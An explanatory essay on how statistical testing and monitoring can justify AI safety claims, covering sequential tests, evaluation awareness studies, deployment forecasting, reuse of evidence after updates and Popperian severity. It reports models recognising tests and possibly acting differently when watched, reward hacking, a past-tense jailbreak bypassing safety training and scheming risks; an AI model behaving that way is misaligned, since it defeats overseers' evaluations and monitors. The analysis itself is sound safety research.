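If the total budget δ is 5%, the first look may use about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many looks there are. Allowing for repeated looks makes the estimate less precise. With a look after every observation, the paper's simplest interval still extends about 0.4 percentage points either side of the average after a million observations. That is narrow enough for tracking how often a model refuses requests, but hundreds of times too wide for the assistant's claim.

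For rare failures, the company could use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares how well two failure rates explain the data so far. Suppose the company compares its claimed rate, 1 in 100,000, with a rate twice as high. Each failure is twice as likely under the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio. Each interaction without a failure is slightly less likely under the higher rate, and reduces the ratio by about one part in 100,000. After n interactions and k failures, the ratio is about

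2ᵏ × e^(−n/100,000)

The company raises the alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20. Reaching 20 on the first day would take 19 failures, compared with the 10 expected at the claimed rate. If the ratio falls below 1/20, the data are strong evidence against the higher rate. Between those two values, the company keeps collecting data.

Checking the ratio often does no harm, because it behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. If the claimed rate is true, the ratio's expected value after the next interaction equals its current value. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when they choose to stop. This result is Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) traces to 1939. Zhou and colleagues call the approach "testing by betting" and the gambler's running total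 an e-process.

If the company runs such bets against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates that no bet has ruled out, it has a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. This guarantee holds even if the company looks at the results at any time and stops for any reason. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with decisions whose correctness becomes known only later, sets out the same theory, but its evaluation uses simpler thresholds.

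Zhou and colleagues used their betting methods to audit a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their automated auditor used each result to choose where to test next, and concentrated on the weak categories. In some experiments, such audits reached a valid conclusion after only about 20 observations.

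A pass was harder to interpret. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a serious weakness, because they rarely tested where the weakness was. The researchers showed that passing implies robustness only if the auditor would eventually find a weakness if one existed. They also proved that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up the planned testing budget.

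Other researchers have built monitors for particular kinds of change. *WATCH* (2025) extends a betting method for checking whether new data still resemble the old. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether a credit model's predictions still distinguish risky loans from safe ones, while ignoring changes in the overall number of defaults. It therefore doesn't raise an alarm every time the economy weakens, but a lender that also wants to know when defaults rise overall needs a second monitor.

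### Attackers and clustered failures

Even a valid sequential test covers only the interactions so far. After a month without a failure, and with perfect recall, the company's upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 10 million. Suppose that evening somebody posted a trick online that makes the assistant delete records. If 1 in 1,000 of the next day's million interactions used it successfully, the assistant would delete 1,000 records.

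The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. It also warns that when many applications rely on the same model, one fault can affect all of them. A company that monitors ten products built on one model may see them all fail on the same day, so it shouldn't treat their clean records as ten independent pieces of evidence.

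Failures can also cluster without an attacker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes two ways this can happen. Several inputs in a row may fall in an area that the software handles badly, or the first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. For example, the assistant might mistake one customer for another at the start of a conversation and then change the wrong record ten times.

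The whole conversation then counts as one trial, just as a scenario and its rewordings did in the pre-release tests. If conversations average ten interactions, a day with no detected failures and perfect recall gives a bound of 3 in 100,000 conversations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* provides sequential tests for this situation, in which the analyst updates the evidence one cluster at a time.

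### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, which a conventional program can't do unless somebody gives it a way to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

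The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones, so models released since then may well do better still. The scores depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts, and Li and colleagues corrected for this. They measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, so the results don't show whether it would wonder if it was being tested without being asked, or act differently if it did.

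Evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models whose parameters are public and found that 24 could detect evaluations better than chance. Presenting a request as hypothetical cut outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. The framing had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on harmful requests, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. However, a model might comply with a hypothetical request because the request seems harmless, not because the model has recognised a test. Nayan and colleagues concluded that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in deployment.

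The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. Li and colleagues note that a model that notices a test might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences.

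This problem is worst for fixed tests, because the model may see the same recognisable questions every week. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it at OpenAI by testing with real conversations. They removed the final answer from users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write a replacement. A grading model counted the failures. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compared the two failure rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Signs of evaluation awareness were about as common in the simulations as in real use, and much rarer than in traditional tests.

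The forecasts were useful, but their accuracy varied. When the rate of a failure changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming each failure would be as common as in the previous model.

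These rates also include only the failures the grader detected. If it misses a kind of failure before and after release, the forecast will look accurate and the failure will stay hidden. The study used one company's consumer chat product and left out business customers, files and coding agents. Outsiders could run similar tests on public conversations, which Williams and colleagues found gave weaker but informative predictions. OpenAI cautions that older chats, which people chose to share, may not contain the more sensitive uses that matter today.

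### What monitoring still lacks

NIST's work drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for what to monitor, which methods to use or what to do when something looks wrong. Workshop participants asked for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction.

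Several of the gaps make it hard to estimate the terms of the 3/(n × s) formula. Monitoring teams often lack reliable answers to check a model's output against, or get them late, and they can't measure recall without them. The number of interactions may also be uncertain, because developers may not see how other companies use their models, and records of a system's activity can be scattered across servers. One participant said people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Participants also had trouble detecting gradual changes in performance, and human reviewers may not keep up as use grows.

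Even a company that measures well may have little reason to share what it finds. Participants said that incentives to report incidents are weak and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed also raise the possibility that a system will behave differently when it detects the monitor. NIST's release page for the document (2026) still lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks as open questions.

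Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners said but didn't measure how many companies have each problem. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. Still, a company that wants to justify deployment by monitoring currently has to choose most of its methods and thresholds itself.

### Harm before detection

However good the monitoring, some failures will happen before anyone can act on it. The expected number is

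failure rate × daily use × delay in days

Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (satisfying the training signal without doing what the developers intended). They predicted it would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but in real use it appeared in 35.2. At that rate, a hypothetical service that gives a million responses a day and takes a week to correct a problem would produce about 2,460 failures, compared with 119 at the forecast rate.

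The delay before the record-keeping assistant is switched off includes the time to detect a failure and the time to respond. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, roughly the highest rate consistent with its failure-free tests, and it ruins 100 records a day. With 20% recall, the company detects one failure in five, so the first detection comes on average with the fifth ruined record, a little over an hour after launch. If staff then take two days to confirm the problem and switch the assistant off, it ruins another 200. Doubling the recall would save two or three records, while halving the response time would save 100.

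Recall matters much more when the company tolerates some failures and is watching for an increase. Suppose the true rate is 2 in 100,000, twice the claim. With perfect recall, the sequential test described earlier raises the alarm in just under a day on average. With 20% recall, the company detects only four failures a day instead of 20, and the alarm takes four to five days. By then the assistant has ruined about 80 to 95 records, compared with fewer than 20 under perfect recall.

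With the smaller launch of 10,000 interactions a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the first detection would take about five days. But the assistant would have ruined only about seven records by the time staff switched it off.

Detecting failures after release doesn't help if a single failure is unacceptable. In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which concerns events with 1,000 or more deaths, the first failure detected might be the disaster itself. The developer can monitor only for earlier signs, such as attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and must then argue separately how often those attempts would lead to deaths.

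## How much old evidence still counts when the model or its use changes?

Suppose the record-keeping assistant has a clean month of 30 million interactions, with perfect monitor recall, and the company then retrains it to handle refunds better. If all 30 million interactions still count, the upper bound stays at 1 in 10 million. If none do, the company has almost as little evidence as it had before its first test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that current practice is often one of these extremes. Reusing all the evidence risks overconfidence, while discarding it all wastes expensive data.

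### What can change

A safety claim names a model, a use, a kind of failure and a rate, and a change can affect any of them.

| What changes | Part of the claim affected | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | The model | Training on refunds also alters how it handles changes of address |
| Prompts and supplied documents | The use, and so the rate | A new instruction to settle requests quickly makes it skip a confirmation |
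| Tools | The kind of failure | With access to email, it can send one customer's details to another |
| Permissions | The kind of failure | An account that could only read records can now delete them |
| Safeguards | The rate | A clerk stops approving changes, so more mistakes reach the records |
| Users | The use, and so the rate | Resellers start using it to manage thousands of accounts each |
| Attack methods | The rate | Somebody publishes a new trick, and the company has changed nothing |
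| Learning during use | The model, continually | Each customer's correction slightly alters the weights |

New weights put every earlier result in doubt. The other changes are easier to overlook because the model itself may be the same. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers wrote their own description of the system that DeepMind might be deploying. It had 11 components, including memory, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the work, but DeepMind's evaluations had tested only the language model. The reviewers pointed out that prompts and stored memory can give a model knowledge of its surroundings that it lacked in a test. The software around the model can also chain together actions that each look harmless.

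A company may not know that the model it uses has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many applications depend on models that another firm maintains and may update without notice.

Some changes barely weaken old evidence. If the company takes away the assistant's permission to delete records, its history of not deleting them is still favorable evidence. Cases are harder when somebody believes the change is harmless but can't be sure.

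### Stating only the beliefs you can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate with beliefs of that kind. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and updates it with test results. Few people could defend a complete prior, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing one for convenience adds unjustified assumptions. When tests produce no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on those assumptions.

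The conservative method requires the assessor to state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident, based on the design, that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim given the test results, and the assessor reports that confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case forecast for possibly fault-free software was an early use of this idea.

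For one unchanged system with a clean record, the least favourable prior contains only two failure rates. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the system meets its design goal g, and let p be the higher rate that they want to rule out. The prior puts probability θ on g itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where the system breaks the claim but is most likely to get through the tests unnoticed. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

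θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the company is 90% confident that the assistant meets a goal of 1 in a million, and wants 95% confidence in its claim of 1 in 100,000. Its 30,000 clean tests raise its confidence in that claim from 90% to about 92%. It would need about 83,000 clean tests to reach 95%, compared with 300,000 under the 3/n rule. If it were initially only 10% confident that the assistant met the goal, it would need about 570,000. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the stated beliefs, unlike the 95% in the 3/n rule.

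Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. With the classical method, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as those drivers. A developer who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than they are needs only 69 million. This reduction comes entirely from the prior confidence, so the developer has to justify the 90% with other evidence, such as verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car.

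A calculation is also conservative only for the claim it was made for. Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another. If the company reused the prior above to forecast its chance of a week without failures, the forecast could be too optimistic.

### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car that has operated safely in a city during autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The car, its software and the roads stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic changes. They count the evidence in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road.

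Their assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

- In each season, there is an 80% probability that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is a 90% probability that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

The second belief rests on the conditions in each season. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% of summer ones. That difference makes the belief reasonable, but no formula leads from those two percentages to 0.9, so somebody has to set that number by judgment.

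Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 in the claim, based on 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether the winter results carry over to summer.

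These numbers illustrate the method, and 1,000 to 120 is not a general exchange rate. The short paper omits the proof, and its figures don't quite follow from its stated beliefs. For 200 clean summer scenarios alone, the least favourable case gives a confidence of about 0.827. The same calculation makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones instead of 120. On either figure, the old evidence still counts, but for much less than the number of scenarios suggests.

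The example also holds the system fixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left software updates, the change that matters most for AI developers, to future work.

### A new version that should be no worse

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues had already used the same mathematics for a new version of a car as for a new city. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles are enough for it too. If the developer is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed.

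The same formula gives these figures for a retrained assistant whose previous version had 83,000 clean interactions:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean interactions needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 24,000 |
| 95% | 91,000 |
| 90% | 146,000 |
| 80% | 219,000 |

If the company ignored the old version and was 90% confident in the new one's design, it would need 83,000. So in this example, relying on the old record saves testing only if the company is at least 96% confident that the update did no harm. This is because the calculation behind the table includes no direct belief about the new version's design, only assumptions about how it compares with the old one.

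A longer clean record reduces the new testing needed, but only up to a point. At 99% confidence, the company would need no new tests if the old version had between about 115,000 and 1.5 million clean interactions. But with the full 30 million from its clean month, it would need more than 3 million clean interactions on the new version, or about three days of traffic.

Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A system that only just met its goal of 1 in a million would have failed about 30 times in that month, so the old version must be far better than its goal. But none of the company's stated beliefs implies that the new one is equally good. On the least favourable reading, the old version was exceptional and the new one isn't. The company could avoid this result by stating and defending some confidence that its systems do much better than the goal. It should also compare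 the answer with the one it would get by ignoring the old record, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

### Can a developer defend "no worse" for a language model?

The assessor of the self-driving car could use weather and traffic statistics for comparison. A developer who retrains a language model has no comparison that simple, because training that adds a useful skill may also change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

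The abilities that make a model useful sometimes also make it dangerous. DeepMind's safety case relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's lack of stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The external reviewers replied that developers want to improve the abilities behind both. Situational awareness helps a model carry out tasks on its own. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception draws on an understanding of what other people think, which is useful in almost any conversation. A developer who has spent months improving these abilities can hardly claim 99% confidence that the next model is no more capable of scheming.

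The claim is easier to defend when something other than the model prevents the failure. If the assistant's database account still can't delete anything, retraining doesn't affect that protection. The mechanism that saves old versions of records also works as before, although it might be needed more often with the new model. The company can reuse nearly all its evidence for those parts of the argument, but it needs new evidence about how often the model proposes a bad change.

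A good history of updates also gives some support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a development method by its record, 21 harmless updates out of 21 would justify about 96% confidence that the next will be harmless. But the company would have to know that all 21 were harmless and that the next update is of the same kind. An update that lets the assistant plan over several days for the first time is probably of a different kind.

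Another option is to test the old and new versions side by side. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a template for updates in which the developer shows "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. This works for common failures but can easily miss a large increase in rare ones. If the old assistant failed once in a million interactions and the new one failed ten times as often, once in 100,000, both would probably pass 30,000 tests without a failure, and the comparison would find no difference.

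In the same paper's case study, a government office planned to have a language model replace one of the two people who score tenders. In a trial of 200 invented tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of a human and the model 2.8%. The paper treats this as showing that the new arrangement is no worse. But the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200, so the trial can't distinguish a small improvement from a small deterioration. A stronger argument is that 2.8% is below the 5% limit the office had set for inconsistency, although two reviewers can be consistent and still be wrong.

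### Models that learn while people use them

So far, each update has had a date from which the company could start counting evidence again. Continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it interacts with users, would remove that starting point. A chatbot's memory and its ability to look up documents don't change the weights, and the company can delete a stored document that causes harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once it is in a model's weights.

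Developers have good commercial reasons to want continual learning. A coding assistant trained in January has no information about software released in March, and it may repeat a mistake that a user has corrected many times. But continual learning updates the same weights that hold what the model learned in safety training, and can overwrite it.

The Initiative describes how this could happen without an attacker. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant refuses to explain how to exploit a vulnerability, and the user replies, usually truthfully, that they are a security professional. If the model learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often when people object. It may also pick up knowledge of attacks from honest discussions with security researchers. After six months, the refusal and capability tests no longer describe the model people are using.

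Monitoring is also harder to interpret. A month's results give the average failure rate over the month, not the rate at the end. If the assistant's rate rose steadily from zero to 2 in 100,000, the average would equal the claimed 1 in 100,000, even though the current rate was twice that. Using only the latest results would reduce this error but leave fewer interactions from which to calculate a bound. If the model also learns from the tests, that alone may raise its scores.

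The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. Developers could also log what a model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Another idea is to check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still present. This could reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changes, but researchers' current methods for finding such mechanisms rely on the model not changing. The Initiative says none of its proposed policy responses is fully developed. In January 2026 it wrote that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale, so for now this is mostly a problem to prepare for.

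### Deciding in advance when evidence expires

A developer can't recalculate everything after each small change, but one under pressure to release may always find a reason to call a change small. Naming the important changes beforehand makes that harder. Some laws define when a changed product needs a new assessment, and medical device makers can get certain changes approved in advance.

The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended that an AI safety case should set out at least:

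- **Re-evaluation triggers**, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat.
- **Monitoring and feedback**, so that near misses, odd behaviour and changes in test results lead to a new estimate of the risk.
- **Validity boundaries**, meaning the model versions, uses and levels of capability outside which the case no longer holds.

DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers called this limit informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. A successor could become much more capable in its second month and still be covered. But a date is a useful backstop because it forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change.

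For the record-keeping assistant, the company might require a new justification after any change to the weights, tools or permissions, if the monitor detects more than a stated number of failures in a week, or if somebody publishes an attack that works on a similar product. A change to the wording of a prompt might need only a short set of tests, unless the results move by more than an agreed amount. For each rule, the company should also specify what happens to the assistant during the review, because a two-month review offers customers little protection if the new version keeps running at full traffic.

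Few published safety cases go this far. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. At most 10% of them linked their claims to operational monitoring and governance actions. Many also failed to say how recent the evidence had to be, or called a system "no worse" than another without establishing whether the other was safe. The reviewers collected the studies in August 2025, and several weren't about AI. The 10% figure comes from published research, so it doesn't show how many companies keep their safety arguments up to date.

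Triggers also depend on somebody noticing the change. If the assistant runs on another firm's model, the company needs either a contract that requires notice of updates or a version the supplier has promised not to change. Rerunning its regular tests would catch an update that changed the assistant's general behaviour, but would almost certainly miss one that only raised the rate of ruined records from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

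## When does surviving tests justify accepting a safety claim?

The record-keeping assistant has passed 30,000 tests without a serious failure, and the company is deciding whether to accept the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. It could accept the claim once the probability that it is true reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It could consider how severe the tests were, meaning how likely they were to give a worse result if the claim was false. Or it could follow a standard from safety engineering and accept the claim when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

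### A probability threshold

"95% confident" can describe how reliable a method is, as in the 3/n rule, or how likely the claim is to be true. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, associate the first meaning with frequentist statistics and the second with Bayesian statistics. A manager who hears the phrase probably thinks the claim is 95% likely to be true, whichever calculation the analyst did.

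A Bayesian answer needs a prior, and when failures are rare the prior can matter more than the tests. Suppose three assessors see the same 30,000 clean tests but start from different priors that people might choose when they have no strong opinion:

| Prior | Probability of "at most 1 in 100,000" before the tests | The same after the tests | Probability of "at most 1 in 10,000" after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
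| All failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 0.001% | 26% | 95% |
| The Jeffreys prior, a common default that favours rates near 0 and 1 | 0.2% | 56% | 99% |
| Each tenfold range from 1 in 100 million up to 1 is equally likely | 38% | 88% | 99.8% |

The assessors nearly agree on whether the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a system that failed that often would probably have failed during the 30,000 tests. They disagree widely on whether the rate is below 1 in 100,000, because a system that failed that often would average only 0.3 failures in 30,000 tests. The tests would probably find no failures whether the true rate was slightly above that limit or far below it.

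Cella and Martin argue that if an analyst picks a prior by default, the resulting probability no longer represents anyone's belief and may not be reliable in the frequentist sense either. They cite the false confidence theorem, which proves that any such method tends to give high probabilities to some false claims. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 2 in 100,000. It would still pass all 30,000 tests slightly more than half the time, and whenever it did, the assessor with the third prior would be 88% confident in a false claim.

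Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't need a full prior, but someone still has to justify the beliefs it starts from on grounds other than the tests the model passed.

### Corroboration and severity

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the idea that passing tests makes a theory more probable. He said instead that a theory is corroborated when it survives serious attempts to refute it. In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (2025), the psychologist Mark Rubin sets out Popper's measure of how severe such an attempt is:

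probability of the evidence, given the hypothesis and background knowledge ÷ probability of the evidence, given background knowledge alone

If the assistant fails at a rate of exactly one in 100,000 interactions, the chance of 30,000 clean tests is about 74%. Suppose that people who know similar assistants would have given this one a 70% chance of a clean run without relying on the safety claim. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 1.06, so the tests have hardly challenged the claim. If they would have given it only a 5% chance, the ratio is about 15. Popper wanted the evidence to be surprising, with a probability well below one half on background knowledge alone.

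He also wanted crucial tests, in which the theory and a serious rival predict different results. The 30,000 tests are crucial against a rival claim that the assistant fails once in 1,000 interactions, since that claim predicts about 30 failures. They provide almost no evidence against a rival rate of 2 in 100,000.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo found Popper's measure inadequate because it compares only the statements of the hypothesis and the evidence, and leaves out how people produced and selected the evidence. In her account, a claim is severely tested if it passes "a test that probably would have found flaws, were they present", as the psychologist Brian Haig quotes her in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019).

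This definition gives a number for the assistant. The claim that its failure rate is at most p is false if the true rate is higher, and the hardest false case to detect is a rate only just above p. The chance that n independent tests would have produced at least one failure in that case is

severity = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 30,000 clean tests, the severity depends heavily on the claim:

| Claim about the failure rate | Severity |
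|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | Above 0.9999 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 |
| At most 1 in 20,000 | 0.78 |
| At most 1 in 50,000 | 0.45 |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 0.26 |
| At most 1 in 1 million | 0.03 |

So the company has severely tested the claim of 1 in 10,000, but not the claim it wants to make. A severity of 0.26 means that a test this short would miss a rate just above the limit about three times in four. It doesn't mean that the claim is probably false, or that it has a 26% chance of being true.

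The table also shows why a confidence interval can mislead. The company's 95% interval contains every rate from 0 to 1 in 10,000, and a reader may assume that the evidence supports all of them equally. Haig criticizes the usual way of reporting intervals for treating all the values inside alike, even though the test has probed some of them only weakly.

Selective reporting lowers severity in Mayo's sense. Suppose the company draws ten sets of 30,000 tests and reports only a clean one. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, each set has a 5% chance of being clean, but there is a 40% chance that at least one will be. The severity of the reported result is therefore 0.60 instead of 0.95. Popper's measure would not change, because the report contains the same evidence. As Rubin explains, Popper relied on other scientists to criticise a biased researcher's theory. Their criticism offers less protection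 when they can't run the company's model.

One remedy is to publish the test plan in advance, so outsiders can see any departure from it. Rubin argues that this doesn't help much if the plan allows departures, because nobody knows how often the researchers would have made them in other runs. For example, the company might reserve the right to discard failures caused by faulty test equipment. If it would wrongly discard half of all real failures, the severity for 1 in 10,000 falls to 0.78. Outsiders can't make that correction without knowing the share.

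### Why many weak tests may not make a severe one

Small batches of tests add up if each has its own chance of finding the flaw. A batch of 3,000 tests with no failures has a severity of only 0.26 for the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Ten independent batches like it have a combined severity of 0.95, the same as a single batch of 30,000.

Passing many test suites is no stronger evidence of safety than passing one if they all miss the same flaws. Suppose 20 suites each have a 10% chance of exposing a certain flaw. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one suite exposes it is 88%. If the same team wrote all 20, and all of them expose the flaw or none does depending on whether the team thought of it, the probability is still 10%.

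Tests that severely test a broad claim can also leave parts of it weakly tested. Suppose the company's 30,000 tests cover 30 kinds of request, with 1,000 tests of each. They severely test the claim that the average failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But the severity is below 0.10 for the claim that no kind of request fails more often than that, because 1,000 tests of a kind that fails slightly more often would usually produce no failures.

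Rubin cites Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, who object to Mayo's building a general claim out of small tested ones because the more parts a theory has, the less probable it is that all of them are true. This is a strong objection if severity is a kind of probability that the claim is true. But if severity is the chance of detecting an error, adding parts doesn't lower it in that way. When the whole claim is false, at least one part is false, and the tests of that part have their usual chance of revealing the error. The company's broad claim is then about as well tested as its least tested part, so the company can tell where to test next.

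### Does past survival justify a prediction?

Customers care about how the assistant will behave in the future, but the tests only record its past behavior. The philosopher Wesley Salmon used this problem to argue against Popper in *Rational prediction* (Salmon, 1981). The paper discusses what Popper called the "pragmatic problem of induction", the question of what entitles people to rely on a prediction when they act.

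Salmon accepted that a failed test gives a reason to reject a generalisation. But if a test finds no failure, Popper allows only the conclusion that the generalisation has not been refuted. Salmon wrote that we then "have no basis for rational prediction" (quoted in *Salmon on rational prediction*, 2020), because reports of past observations contain nothing about the future. He had already argued to Popper's followers in 1965 that science either uses induction or makes no predictions.

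Popper replied that a person who has to act should prefer the best-tested theory, since no choice could be more rational. The blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) offers another defence, that demanding a justification for every prediction leads to an endless regress. On this view, people should make predictions in ways that have so far withstood criticism, and act so that their mistakes are easy to spot.

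Popper endorsed John Watkins's answer to Salmon. Watkins tried to justify preferring well-tested theories without using induction. He argued that the evidence favours the principle that, over all human history, such theories have done better than theories that failed their tests. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) objects that nobody has to act in the past, and that extending the argument to the future assumes the induction Watkins wanted to avoid.

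The Popperian advice suits a small launch that the company can reverse. If the assistant starts with 10,000 interactions a day and staff can quickly find and undo its mistakes, the company doesn't need to be sure how it will behave next year. But Salmon seems to be right that the advice gives no reason to expect an assistant that passed all 30,000 tests to ruin fewer records tomorrow than one that failed ten times.

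Mayo avoids his objection by accepting that some inferences go beyond the data. Anyone who uses the 3/n rule also makes such an inference, because they assume that future interactions will resemble the tested ones. The company can look for evidence about that assumption by comparing test requests with real requests, or by checking whether the supplier has changed the model. More tests of the same kind don't provide this evidence, even if the model passes them all.

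### When no credible doubts remain

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) builds its standard around such assumptions. Under its indefeasibility criterion, a belief is justified when people have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may stay unresolved, but decision-makers must examine and consciously accept them.

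To make doubts easier to find, Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of a safety argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For the assistant's test results, the premises might be that the checking software recognises every unauthorised change, that staff ran the tests correctly, and that they tested the version the company will release. These premises don't guarantee that the results are sound, so the company must add a "side claim" that nothing else could have made the results misleading. A reviewer can challenge the side claim by pointing out, for example, that the testers had seen the model's training data.

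The reviewer looks for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a customer's deleted record. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle that engineers validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation didn't test how the oracle handles the changed ones.

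They suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they describe is

(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

A value near zero means the evidence is weak, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the assistant fails once in 100,000 interactions. The 30,000 clean tests score 0.87 against the alternative that it fails once in 10,000, but only 0.15 against the alternative that it fails twice in 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements of low, medium or high, but asking the question can also expose a badly worded claim. "The system passed N tests" is true of almost any system tested for long enough, if nobody counts the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby replace it with N successive tests without a failure, and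 no other failures.

Reviewers can also write a countercase, which is a full argument that the system is unsafe. A separate team may do this better than the developers, because the developers want their safety argument to succeed. A countercase needs only one strong defeater, which is an objection that undermines the safety argument.

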